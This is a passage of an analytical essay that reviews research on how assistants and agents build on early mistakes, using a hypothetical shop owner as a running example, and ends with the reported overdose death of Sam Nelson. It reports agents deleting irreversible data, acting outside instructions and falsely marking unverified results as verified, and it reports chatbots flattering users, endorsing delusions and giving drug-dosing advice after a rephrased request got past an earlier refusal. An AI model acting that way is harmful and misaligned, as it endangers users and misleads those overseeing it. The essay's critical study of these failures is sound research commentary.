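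To test their account, Liu and colleagues added a second model, a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it to the assistant. GPT-5.2's reported average across four kinds of task was 92.7% when it received the whole task at once (the four scores actually average 91.1%), 48.5% when the task came in pieces, and 72.6% when the mediator rewrote those pieces. For GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the score from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a memory system reached 56.5% and summaries 54.7%, which suggests that forgetting isn't the main problem.

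But the mediator both makes the request clearer and hides the assistant's earlier replies. Under one of the rules that Liu and colleagues print as an example, it must use only information from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The improvement would be just as likely if the earlier replies had caused the problem.

They also argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information about what the user means. The split tasks don't support this. The conversation contains all the facts by the last turn, and models do nearly as well as usual when they get the same shards in one message. The high code scores of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 also suggest that a model can learn to handle split tasks without a mediator.

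A fair test would separately vary how clear the request is and whether the conversation includes earlier replies. Laban and colleagues tested three of the four combinations with GPT-4o on the same four kinds of task.

| | Earlier conversation present | Earlier replies absent |
|---|---|---|
| Request in pieces | 59.1 | Not tested |
| Complete request in the last message | 76.6 | 90.9 |

In the lower left cell, the user ended the conversation by restating all the facts. This raised the score by 17.5 points, as Liu and colleagues would expect if the model had trouble putting the request together. But the score was still 14.3 points lower than when the model received the same complete request with no earlier conversation. Since the final request was very clear, the earlier conversation itself must have lowered the score. That conversation includes the user's fragments as well as the model's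 replies, so the 14.3 points are not all due to the replies.

The "Acknowledged" replay, which removed the model's replies but left the request in pieces, comes closest to the missing condition. The average gain over five models was only 2.7 points. Restating the request helps only partly if the old conversation remains.

Two other results each support a different explanation. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, models scored 5.7 points lower when a single message described a change the user had accepted, and 7.5 points lower when it described one the user had rejected, than when the message stated the same task directly. The models had no earlier replies of their own to rely on, so they must have had trouble working out which decision was in force. In the medical benchmark, by contrast, the question was clear from the start, and Med42-70B still did worse after answering early.

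Both explanations are therefore partly right. If the assistant misreads Karin, she could ask it directly whether she should close the shop. If its earlier replies influence it, she would do better to ask in a new conversation, with the sales figures but without the old advice.

Neither step would supply the missing fact, however. The user says that Jay's snowballs melt, so a model that reads the message correctly has all the information it needs. But Karin doesn't know whether strangers will pay her price, so even an assistant that understood her perfectly and had forgotten its first yes would have to notice that nobody had checked and suggest a way to find out.

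## What records of AI agents show after a first mistake

Once Karin's assistant runs her advertising as an agent, its assumption about demand can cost her money even if she doesn't act on it herself. Agents' mistakes can also be more serious because some of their actions can't be undone. If Karin stops a campaign, she still can't recover the money already spent on it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run (one attempt at a task) that shows both problems. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 steps waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

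Agents leave a record of every command and result, so researchers can follow a mistake from one step to the next. Most of these records come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks where nobody has savings at risk or grows attached to a plan. The records can show whether an agent builds on its own mistake or revisits it, but not whether a user would have gone along with it.

### Marking the first mistake

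In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs by AI agents. In 1,851 runs, the agent typed commands into a terminal. In another 565 it worked on repairs to real software projects, and in 102 it analyzed biological data. The agents in the first two groups used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

A step counted as a mistake only if it met three conditions:

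- It was a decision that changed something, so merely reading a file didn't count.
- It was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.
- It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

Two people independently looked for the first such step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement on the step was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

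The second condition matters in a case like Karin's because a shop can fail through bad luck, and reasonable advice would then look wrong in hindsight. But the assistant's first yes was weak even given only what it knew at the time, because it hadn't asked who bought the wool.

Rahman and colleagues allow for recovery because a later step can offset an earlier mistake, although the third condition, taken literally, would rule it out.

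### How often agents recovered

About 1,120 runs contained a first mistake, and the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged in its written reasoning that anything had gone wrong. When an agent noticed the mistake, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Recovery here means the agent solved the task, which is a looser standard than premise revision. An agent could recover without returning to its mistake if the mistake didn't matter. The rate also leaves out 588 runs, about 43% of all failures, in which annotators found no single first mistake. Those runs went wrong gradually, through several weak decisions. Some annotators might put Karin's conversation in that group, since the advice to hire a photographer was arguably as poor as the first yes.

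After a first mistake, agents solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, but the rate was 72% for software tasks and only 19% for terminal tasks. Most of the runs were terminal tasks, so a different mix would have given a very different average.

Software agents recovered more often than terminal agents, even though they overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases and terminal agents usually noticed theirs. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback. Software projects often come with tests, which can show that something is wrong even when the agent hasn't noticed, and then confirm that a repair worked. Terminal agents had less to check their repairs against.

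Within each type of task, the recovery rates of agents that noticed the mistake and agents that didn't differed by no more than 2 percentage points. So an assistant that merely admits a problem may be no more likely to solve it. But the tasks differed in difficulty, and Rahman and colleagues call their results on recovery and detection directional. A better test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without the feedback.

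Karin's shop is more like a terminal task, because orders come in slowly and are her only test of demand.

### Root faults and inherited ones

A language model sorted 6,967 mistakes into root faults, which are new errors, and inherited faults, which follow from an earlier error. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the most common mistakes at 45.1%, but 35% of them were root faults. Reasoning errors, such as a false assumption about the system, made up 10.8% of all mistakes, and 69% of them were root faults. Reasoning or planning errors came first in 46% of the runs that went wrong.

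As the runs went on, more of the mistakes stemmed from earlier ones, and root faults fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. These figures are approximate, because a second model often classified individual mistakes differently. But they suggest that fixing the latest visible error will often leave its cause in place. For example, if Karin's advertisements fail because strangers don't want the wool at her price, rewriting the advertisements won't help.

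Mistakes also came in clusters. In software tasks, 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. A step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong.

That ratio doesn't prove that each mistake caused the next. If nine runs in ten were easy, with a 1% chance of error at every step, and one in ten was hard, with a 50% chance, errors would cluster even if no step affected the next. The step after a wrong one would be wrong 43% of the time, and the step after a correct one only 3.6% of the time, because most wrong steps would come from the hard runs.

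<br>

That is a ratio of about 12 without any mistake leading to another. More than half of the software and terminal runs contained no wrong step, which fits either explanation. Researchers could test which explanation is right by restarting a run from the same point with and without the mistake.

### A solved task and a lost experiment

In one run, an agent was building a software project when the disk filled up. To make room, it deleted the largest directory it could find. It then finished the task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

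The agent had assumed the directory was expendable and didn't check before acting. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) uses the term "premature commitment" for a similar failure, in which a coding agent edits or submits work before examining the relevant evidence.

Rahman and colleagues searched all the runs for unsafe actions and found 65. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent mentioned no risk. Irreversible, destructive actions were rare in solved runs, occurring in between 3 and 14 of roughly 1,150, depending on which model judged them.

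The step-by-step labels marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct, because an action can advance the task and still destroy something else. A score for Karin's campaign could mislead in the same way, because the advertisements brought in visitors but she lost money on every order.

### Finding the mistake afterwards

People can't read every long record, so Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, which tests whether models can find the first mistake in each failed run. Of the six large models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on software tasks, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest on terminal tasks, at 32.3%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the runs of each type.

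The models also struggled to tell whether a run contained a mistake at all. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged fewer correct runs, about 17%, but caught only 32% of the faulty ones.

This is discouraging for Karin. If a model can rarely find the first mistake in a finished record, an assistant may also struggle to find its own during a conversation.

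Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did better after training on the human labels. Most steps in a run are correct, so a model could score well by approving every step. Rewarding it with the average of two shares, the correct steps it approved and the wrong steps it caught, would still give that strategy 0.5. For failed runs, the researchers multiplied the two shares instead, which reduces the score to zero.

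On runs it was not trained on, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the large models. The researchers then used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a gain of about seven tasks out of 89, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software benchmark. On the science tasks, whose field its training had not covered, the rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

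Choosing the best of several finished attempts doesn't help Karin, because she can open the shop only once. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could also warn of problems during a run, but they didn't test this.

### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

Karin's assistant passed over the evidence in her second message. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 95 failed runs, in which teams of agents mostly answered questions. The first mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run ended.

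In 60 of those 68 runs, an agent had received the evidence but didn't act on it. In 41 of the 60, agents never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Flagging a problem didn't lead agents to revise their premises either. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, and agents often responded with a new plan. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. Karin's assistant did much the same when it moved from pictures to advertising.

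These figures can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the study covered only failed runs and so left out any in which an agent used the evidence and succeeded. A language model did the labelling, and no human has checked its records. For 88 of the runs, the researchers could compare the model's choice of first fault with an existing human label for the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of them.

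In 37 of those 88 runs, the language model placed the fault earlier than people had, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. A review of Karin's case could also place the fault too late if it blamed the loan and overlooked the first yes.

### Errors that agents do repair

Other records look more encouraging. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents later corrected each of 1,403 separate errors without help. The agents corrected 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, often within two or three steps. On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8%, so newer models may be better at correcting themselves.

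Many of these errors were easier to see than a false premise. In one example, an agent booking a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and noticed the mistake at the next step. Karin has no equally clear sign on her screen that strangers don't want her wool.

Fixing only some of the errors was also usually not enough. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had fixed every error, 18.0% when they had fixed only some, and 20.6% when they had fixed none. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap, but a single remaining error can prevent success. For example, Karin's assistant could improve the pictures and the price of wool, and her shop could still lose money.

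A small model, Qwen3-8B, did worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), it corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that had errors.

| Study | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Solving the task after a first mistake | 30.5% |
| Duan and colleagues, desktop tasks | Repairing one particular error | 54.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, web tasks | Repairing one particular error | 32.8% |
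| *ReflectPO* | Correcting one wrong step | 18.7% |
| *ReflectPO* | Correcting every error in a run | 14.2% |

### Short-sighted first steps

The records described so far don't show what would have happened without the first mistake. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changed the first step. The agents answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts that always contained a path to the answer.

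An agent working step by step took whichever link looked best, while an agent with lookahead first simulated where each link might lead. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulated several steps, used the outcomes to re-rate the first step, and took only one step before planning again. They also tested beam search, which keeps several promising paths open but still ranks them by how good each step looks.

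The researchers identified traps, meaning first steps that looked best but led somewhere poor.

| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced every agent to start with a correct step, but all of them failed when the agents had to start with a trap. This is stronger evidence that an early choice can decide the outcome, though the traps were designed to be bad choices.

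The paper also proves that there is no limit to how much reward an agent can miss by choosing on immediate appeal. If an agent always prefers action A to action B because A looks better now, one can construct a task in which A leads to nothing and B leads to a reward of any size. The proof covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

Lookahead would have helped Karin with one part of her decision, because it could have shown on the first day that a shop would probably need photographs, advertising and bulk wool as well as a site. But the agents in the experiment could inspect the network to see what lay ahead, while Karin's assistant cannot learn from a simulation whether strangers will pay her price.

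The language models were also fairly old, with GPT-4o among the strongest. In a simulated household, FLARE completed 77.8% of tasks, and an agent trained by trial and error completed 77.4% without the full planning method. Newer models may therefore have learned some of this foresight in training.

### Settling on a first hypothesis

Two other studies sort failures into types. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 agent runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Two of their seven types, false assumption and history error accumulation, closely fit Karin's case. In history error accumulation, later steps build on an early error. For example, one agent failed to exclude deleted records from a table, then reused the table in every later analysis, so all the totals were too high.

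They conclude that early planning errors shape later steps and become hard to reverse. That is a reasonable reading of the records, but they didn't test it by changing the early plans. Over a long run, an agent can apparently keep an early assumption and still lose track of an early instruction. In another example, a user told an agent never to touch the payments data, and much later the agent proposed changing it.

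The paper also matches its types of failure to incidents with OpenClaw, an agent system in real use. These incidents suggest that similar failures happen outside benchmarks, but there are too few to show how often.

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could discover hidden rules through repeated experiments, such as those of a game about breeding alien organisms. The 33 human players averaged 26.5 points and the best model 14.3. *UltraHorizon* lists eight types of failure, including premature convergence, in which an agent settles on its first hypothesis. In a related failure, DeepSeek-V3 kept crossing blue organisms with white ones for dozens of steps and wrote nearly the same notes each time.

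Luo and colleagues call the underlying cause in-context locking, meaning that an agent gets stuck in its early assumptions or habits. As evidence, they show that one model's choice of words became more predictable as its runs went on. But this would also happen if the model had correctly worked out part of the answer or was just repeating the format of its notes.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) calls settling early premature only when an agent does it before gathering or using evidence that would change its path. So a quick yes might have been good advice if Karin had said that forty strangers bought her wool at full price.

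### Persistence without sunk costs

Sunk-cost reasoning is only one possible explanation when an agent keeps working on a failing plan. The agent may not have noticed the failure, or it may have no better plan. It may also be continuing the pattern of its earlier steps, as the search agents may have done after their dead ends.

The records can't isolate a sunk-cost effect because effort, text and evidence accumulate together as a run proceeds. When Bose varied only the mention of an earlier investment, gpt-oss-120B's decisions hardly changed. So there is little reason to assume that agents persist because of a sunk-cost effect.

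Researchers could test this directly by stopping an agent halfway through a failing plan and giving the same files and results to a fresh copy that hadn't seen the earlier steps. If the fresh copy dropped the plan more often than the original, the history would be the cause. They could then give a third copy the same history but attribute the work to another agent. If that copy also stuck with the plan, the cause would more likely be the text of the history than attachment to its own work.

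## What usage data and chat logs show

The agents in those records worked on test tasks, so no user's savings depended on the result. Chat logs record real users writing about their own lives. But the logs leave out whatever the user doesn't mention, and researchers can't go back and give the user a different first answer.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that the conversation will distort one of three things:

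- **Beliefs.** The assistant may leave the user with a false picture of reality, for instance by confirming a far-fetched suspicion.
- **Values.** The user hands over moral judgments, for instance by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Actions.** The user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

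To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then gave each remaining conversation a rating from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed the study's first two authors when they wrote it, published these approximate rates:

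| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A severe rating for beliefs requires something like confirming a delusion or inventing information. Karin's assistant told her that a few market sales proved demand, which would probably count as mild or moderate.

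The severe rates are uncertain, because the check against human ratings didn't test whether the model could tell severe from moderate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but this counts a "severe" as a match for a "moderate". For actions, moderate ratings were about 53 times as common as severe ones, so wrongly rating one moderate conversation in fifty as severe could produce the whole severe rate. If the model instead rated some severe conversations as moderate, the true rate would be higher.

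Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest share of moderate or severe ratings, at roughly 8% to 9%. The share for business and finance was only about 1.2%, but about a quarter of all conversations touched on those topics, so roughly one in every 320 conversations involved business or finance and was rated moderate or severe.

The study could also miss a case like Karin's. The rating model is given only the transcript, which may contain no evidence that strangers don't want her wool. And she could lose her money even if she made every decision herself, in keeping with her own values.

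### Whether the risk rises within a conversation

To see how risky conversations developed, Sharma and colleagues grouped similar conversations that had moderate or severe ratings, and a model judged from a summary of each group whether the problem grew. It did in most of the groups about beliefs. Users asked for confirmation, got it and built further claims on it, much as in Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spiraling. The assistant usually contributed by agreeing too readily, and seldom by making things up.

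In the most common pattern for actions, users kept returning for help with decisions, but the decisions they handed over did not become more serious. This is some evidence against the idea that stakes normally rise as people keep taking advice, although a substantial number of conversations did escalate.

But the researchers didn't link conversations from the same user. If Karin started a new conversation each month, the site, the photographer and the loan would look like unrelated requests from different people. Each conversation might seem stable on its own, even though she was risking far more by the end.

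Linking Karin's conversations would show that the stakes rose, but not whether the first recommendation caused the rise. People who get a confident yes often wrote a different first message from people who get a cautious reply. Karin's enthusiasm might have led to both the assistant's yes and the loan months later. To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the user's enthusiasm, researchers would need to compare users who asked nearly the same question but got different answers by chance.

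### What users liked and what they regretted

Some transcripts contain hints of what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues call a distortion "actualized" when, for example, a user describes acting on a false belief or regrets sending a message that the assistant wrote. They found signs of actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), of actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), and of values in none. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the chat to say so.

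To find out how users felt about risky conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

| Conversations | Share of thumbs up compared with average |
|---|---|
| Could distort beliefs, values or actions | Higher |
| User seemed to have acted on distorted values or action advice | Lower |
| User seemed to have adopted false beliefs | Higher |

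Users rated the risky conversations higher than average, except those in which a distortion of values or actions had become real. The lower ratings there are partly a result of how the study defines its categories. Regret is one of the main signs that such a distortion has become real, and a user who expresses regret is likely to give a thumbs down. Someone who sent the assistant's message and was happy with it might not be counted at all. So the lower ratings don't show that people usually change their minds about advice once they have acted on it.

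The result for beliefs is more worrying in Karin's case, because her mistake is a belief. As long as she thinks strangers want her wool, she has no reason to rate the advice badly. She might give the assistant a thumbs up for suggesting the photographer, and a company that relied on ratings would have no warning that anything was wrong.

The ratings have other limits. Each applies to a whole conversation, and people who click the buttons may differ from those who don't. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

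Companies have long used human preferences to train assistants, so if people prefer risky replies, training could make future models worse. Researchers tested this with a preference model, which predicts what people will favour and is used in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. In this test, choosing replies this way neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much.

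Moderate and severe ratings became more common in the thumbs sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. As models made fewer obvious mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, which would have made risky conversations a larger share of the sample.

### The logs of nineteen people

To learn how severe cases unfold, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). The researchers found these people through an online survey, journalists and a support group called the Human Line Project, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

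Every log contains delusions because the researchers selected for them. The study can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions, and it has no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well.

The team developed 28 codes to label what a message does, such as a user saying they feel alone or a chatbot dismissing evidence against a favoured belief. A Gemini model applied the codes to all the messages. To check the model's coding, people coded 560 messages. The model's agreement with the majority was 0.566, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The people's agreement with each other was slightly higher, at 0.613.

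The model also tended to apply codes too often. Of 280 randomly chosen messages in the check, it applied the code in question to 49, while a majority of the human coders applied it to 25.

Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, for instance by calling an idea worth billions. But their definition of sycophancy also includes restating what the user has just said, which occurred in 36.3% of messages and is common in ordinary helpful replies. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much lower the 80% figure would be for other users.

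Two of the 19 people supplied nearly half of all the messages, so the total largely reflects their conversations. A chart in the paper that weights each person equally shows sycophancy at over 70%.

A larger survey, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), collected 185 accounts of harm, about half from users themselves and half from relatives, partners and others. Among the 64 accounts that gave a duration, the median was 12 months of chatbot use, far longer than most experiments last. In about 40% of cases, the person had lost clinical insight, meaning they could not recognise that their beliefs might be symptoms of illness. Such a person is unlikely to reconsider a false premise without help. These accounts come from people who chose to report harm, so they too can't show how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it.

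### Why a long conversation may be cause or effect

To see which messages went with longer conversations, Moore and colleagues also counted how many more messages followed each one. About twice as many followed when the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as followed other messages. More also followed when the chatbot claimed to be sentient, overstated its abilities or told the user that their ideas had grand significance.

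The comparison doesn't establish that declarations of love keep people talking, because it adjusts only for how far through the conversation a message comes, such as halfway. The message at the midpoint of a 1,000-message conversation has about 500 still to come, while the one at the midpoint of a 20-message conversation has about 10. If people express love only in conversations that are already very long, love will appear to predict many more messages even if it has no effect on length.

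A chatbot's affection may keep a user talking, but a user who has been talking for weeks may also become more affectionate and get affection in return. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest too within the next three messages. Loneliness could also cause both the affection and the long conversations.

The length of a conversation is a poor measure of its stakes. Karin writes only a few messages, and one of them leads to a loan.

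### How long a chatbot's own words matter

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, a companion analysis of the same 19 people's logs, addresses cause more directly by examining the order of messages. In its statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades over time. The analysis estimates how strongly the user and the chatbot influence each other and how strongly each one's earlier messages influence their own later ones.

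A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in less than one reply. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages took about two and a half replies to halve. The chatbot often sent new delusional messages before the influence of its old ones had faded, so the influence accumulated. On average, this accumulated influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, a larger effect than any other influence on the chatbot or the user.

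This is the best evidence from real conversations for the third step in Karin's story, where the assistant builds on its own earlier words. But a persistent topic could produce the same pattern. If someone spends an evening on a theory of faster-than-light travel, the chatbot's delusional messages will cluster even if none of them causes the next. The replay experiments on chat models are stronger evidence of cause because researchers changed the earlier replies and observed the result. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that a controlled experiment exposing people to such chatbots would be unethical.

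Researchers can test newer models on old conversations without involving the users again. *DelusionEval* (2026) does this with 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that current chatbots still show the behaviours linked to such spirals. But the conversations had already gone wrong when the new models took over, so the test doesn't show whether these models would have led a user into a spiral.

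### Two weeks of conversation as context

Ordinary conversations can also make a model more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students in the US use a chatbot for their usual questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers, at MIT and Penn State, then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the accounts from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

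Each model answered without context, then with two weeks of a student's conversation, and then with a short profile of the student drawn from that conversation. The profile imitates the memory features of commercial assistants.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
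| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

Four of the five models became more agreeable when given at least one kind of context. The profile had the largest effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreeableness from 30% to about 75%. The increase did not occur in GPT 5.1.

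The experiment is better evidence of cause than the logs are, because the models answered the same questions with and without context. It is less clear which part of the context increased sycophancy. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have encouraged agreement by itself. Unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the students also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to the effect of the real conversations. So some of the increase doesn't depend on the model knowing anything about the user.

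The Llama result is the least reliable because the model produced gibberish with some of the long contexts, and the researchers had to drop 38% of the students' conversations from its results.

Jain and colleagues didn't compare the first week with the second, so their results don't show that sycophancy keeps growing as a conversation continues. The ten conflicts were also unrelated to what the students had discussed, so the models had no earlier recommendation to build on. The study has no data on outcomes because the students never acted on the replies.

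The profile result complicates the advice that Karin should ask about the shop in a new conversation, because a stored profile could carry her premise over and also make the assistant more agreeable.

### Habits in how people ask

Users also bring habits to new conversations. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 people through about 140,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They analyzed only the first message of each conversation, and separated what the person wanted from how they asked for it. In "please write a poem about rain", the poem is the task and "please" is part of the wording.

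Within three to five conversations, people settled into wording their requests in only two to four basic forms. They kept bringing new kinds of tasks, about two for every three conversations. Different people settled on different wording, so they weren't all discovering the same best way to ask.

People tended to keep using words from their first five conversations. Those who had used "please" in that period used it in 29% of their later conversations, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 such words and phrases, people who used one early were about 6 to 49 times as likely as others to use it later.

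Zhu and colleagues describe this as path dependence. But the early draws from Pólya's urn are random, while a person may say "please" in the first conversation and the fiftieth simply because they are polite. The researchers tried to adjust for such differences between people, but early use of "please" is itself a sign of politeness, so their method can't fully separate an early habit from a lasting trait. They acknowledge that logs of this kind can't establish causes.

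When 246 people switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again, so if their habits were path dependent, they weren't locked in.

The study doesn't cover the risks people take, whether the answers were good, or what users did with them. Karin could lose money if she asks only for the next step, such as how to get more visitors, and never whether the shop is still a good idea. This habit would show up mainly in follow-up messages, which the study leaves out.

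## What two reported cases show

Chat logs rarely show what a user did after closing the chat, but reporters and lawyers can sometimes find out. In two cases from 2025, they also had the user's ChatGPT logs. Both cases led to lawsuits against OpenAI, so some details come from the logs and others are only alleged.

### Sam Nelson's questions about drugs

Sam Nelson, a college student in California, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, aged 19. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) is based on 18 months of his conversations with ChatGPT, which his mother gave to reporters. The premise in his case was that he could take drugs safely if ChatGPT guided him.

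ChatGPT rejected that premise at first. On 19 November 2023, Nelson asked how much of a substance would get him high, and said he didn't want to overdose. The chatbot refused and referred him to a health professional. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

By 3 February 2025, a refusal from ChatGPT no longer ended the conversation. When he asked whether he could safely take two drugs together, it said no, but after he reworded the question, it gave him specific advice on how to do it. He was intoxicated during another conversation, which lasted about ten hours. When he suggested taking more next time, ChatGPT called this "a really solid and smart takeaway".

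On 17 May 2025, someone using Nelson's account, apparently a friend, wrote that Nelson had taken a huge amount of a drug. ChatGPT answered that this was a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Nelson survived that day. The reply was ChatGPT's strongest challenge to the premise, but over the next ten hours, as questions about drugs kept coming from the account, it mixed further warnings with advice on getting a stronger effect. When Nelson described a worrying symptom and asked not to hear about the dangers, ChatGPT named a possible cause but told him the feeling was normal and would probably pass.

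Later that month he told his mother about his drinking, and on 30 May she took him to a clinic, where he got a number to call for a psychiatrist. Shortly after midnight he asked ChatGPT whether one drug would relieve the nausea caused by another. It warned him that the combination was dangerous and said to try it only if he hadn't taken alcohol or certain other substances. Then it told him how much to take. He had been drinking, and his mother found him dead that afternoon.

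A toxicologist told SFGATE that the death shows how AI fails to ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. In the messages SFGATE describes, ChatGPT stated the condition about alcohol but left an intoxicated teenager to apply it. Karin's assistant similarly didn't ask who had bought her wool, though far less was at stake.

### What his parents allege and what OpenAI answers

Nelson's parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. They blame GPT-4o for the change in ChatGPT's answers, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). The complaint includes a refusal by ChatGPT from 9 April 2024, about five weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The parents allege that OpenAI, in new guidelines, told the chatbot to inform people about drug use without trying to change their minds.

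They also allege that ChatGPT stored a note about his substance use disorder and used it to tailor its advice, while its earlier warnings dropped out of the limited stretch of conversation that the model could read. If so, his problem was partly the reverse of Karin's, because ChatGPT would have lost its first refusal, while her assistant keeps rereading its first agreement. A note that a user takes drugs, without the accompanying refusals, could make the drug use look like a settled fact.

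Some of the lawyers' statements claim more than the logs support. In the Tech Justice Law Project press release *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one lawyer says that ChatGPT did not give even "the most basic warning" that the mix could be fatal. But the complaint quotes ChatGPT as saying, earlier in that conversation, that mixing such drugs is "how people stop breathing". The logs better support a narrower charge, that ChatGPT identified the danger and made the recommendation anyway.

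OpenAI's spokesperson said that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that its current safeguards handle harmful requests safely. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, which also quotes the spokesperson's reply. The parents want damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health, a newer product that lets users link their medical records. No court is known to have ruled on their claims.

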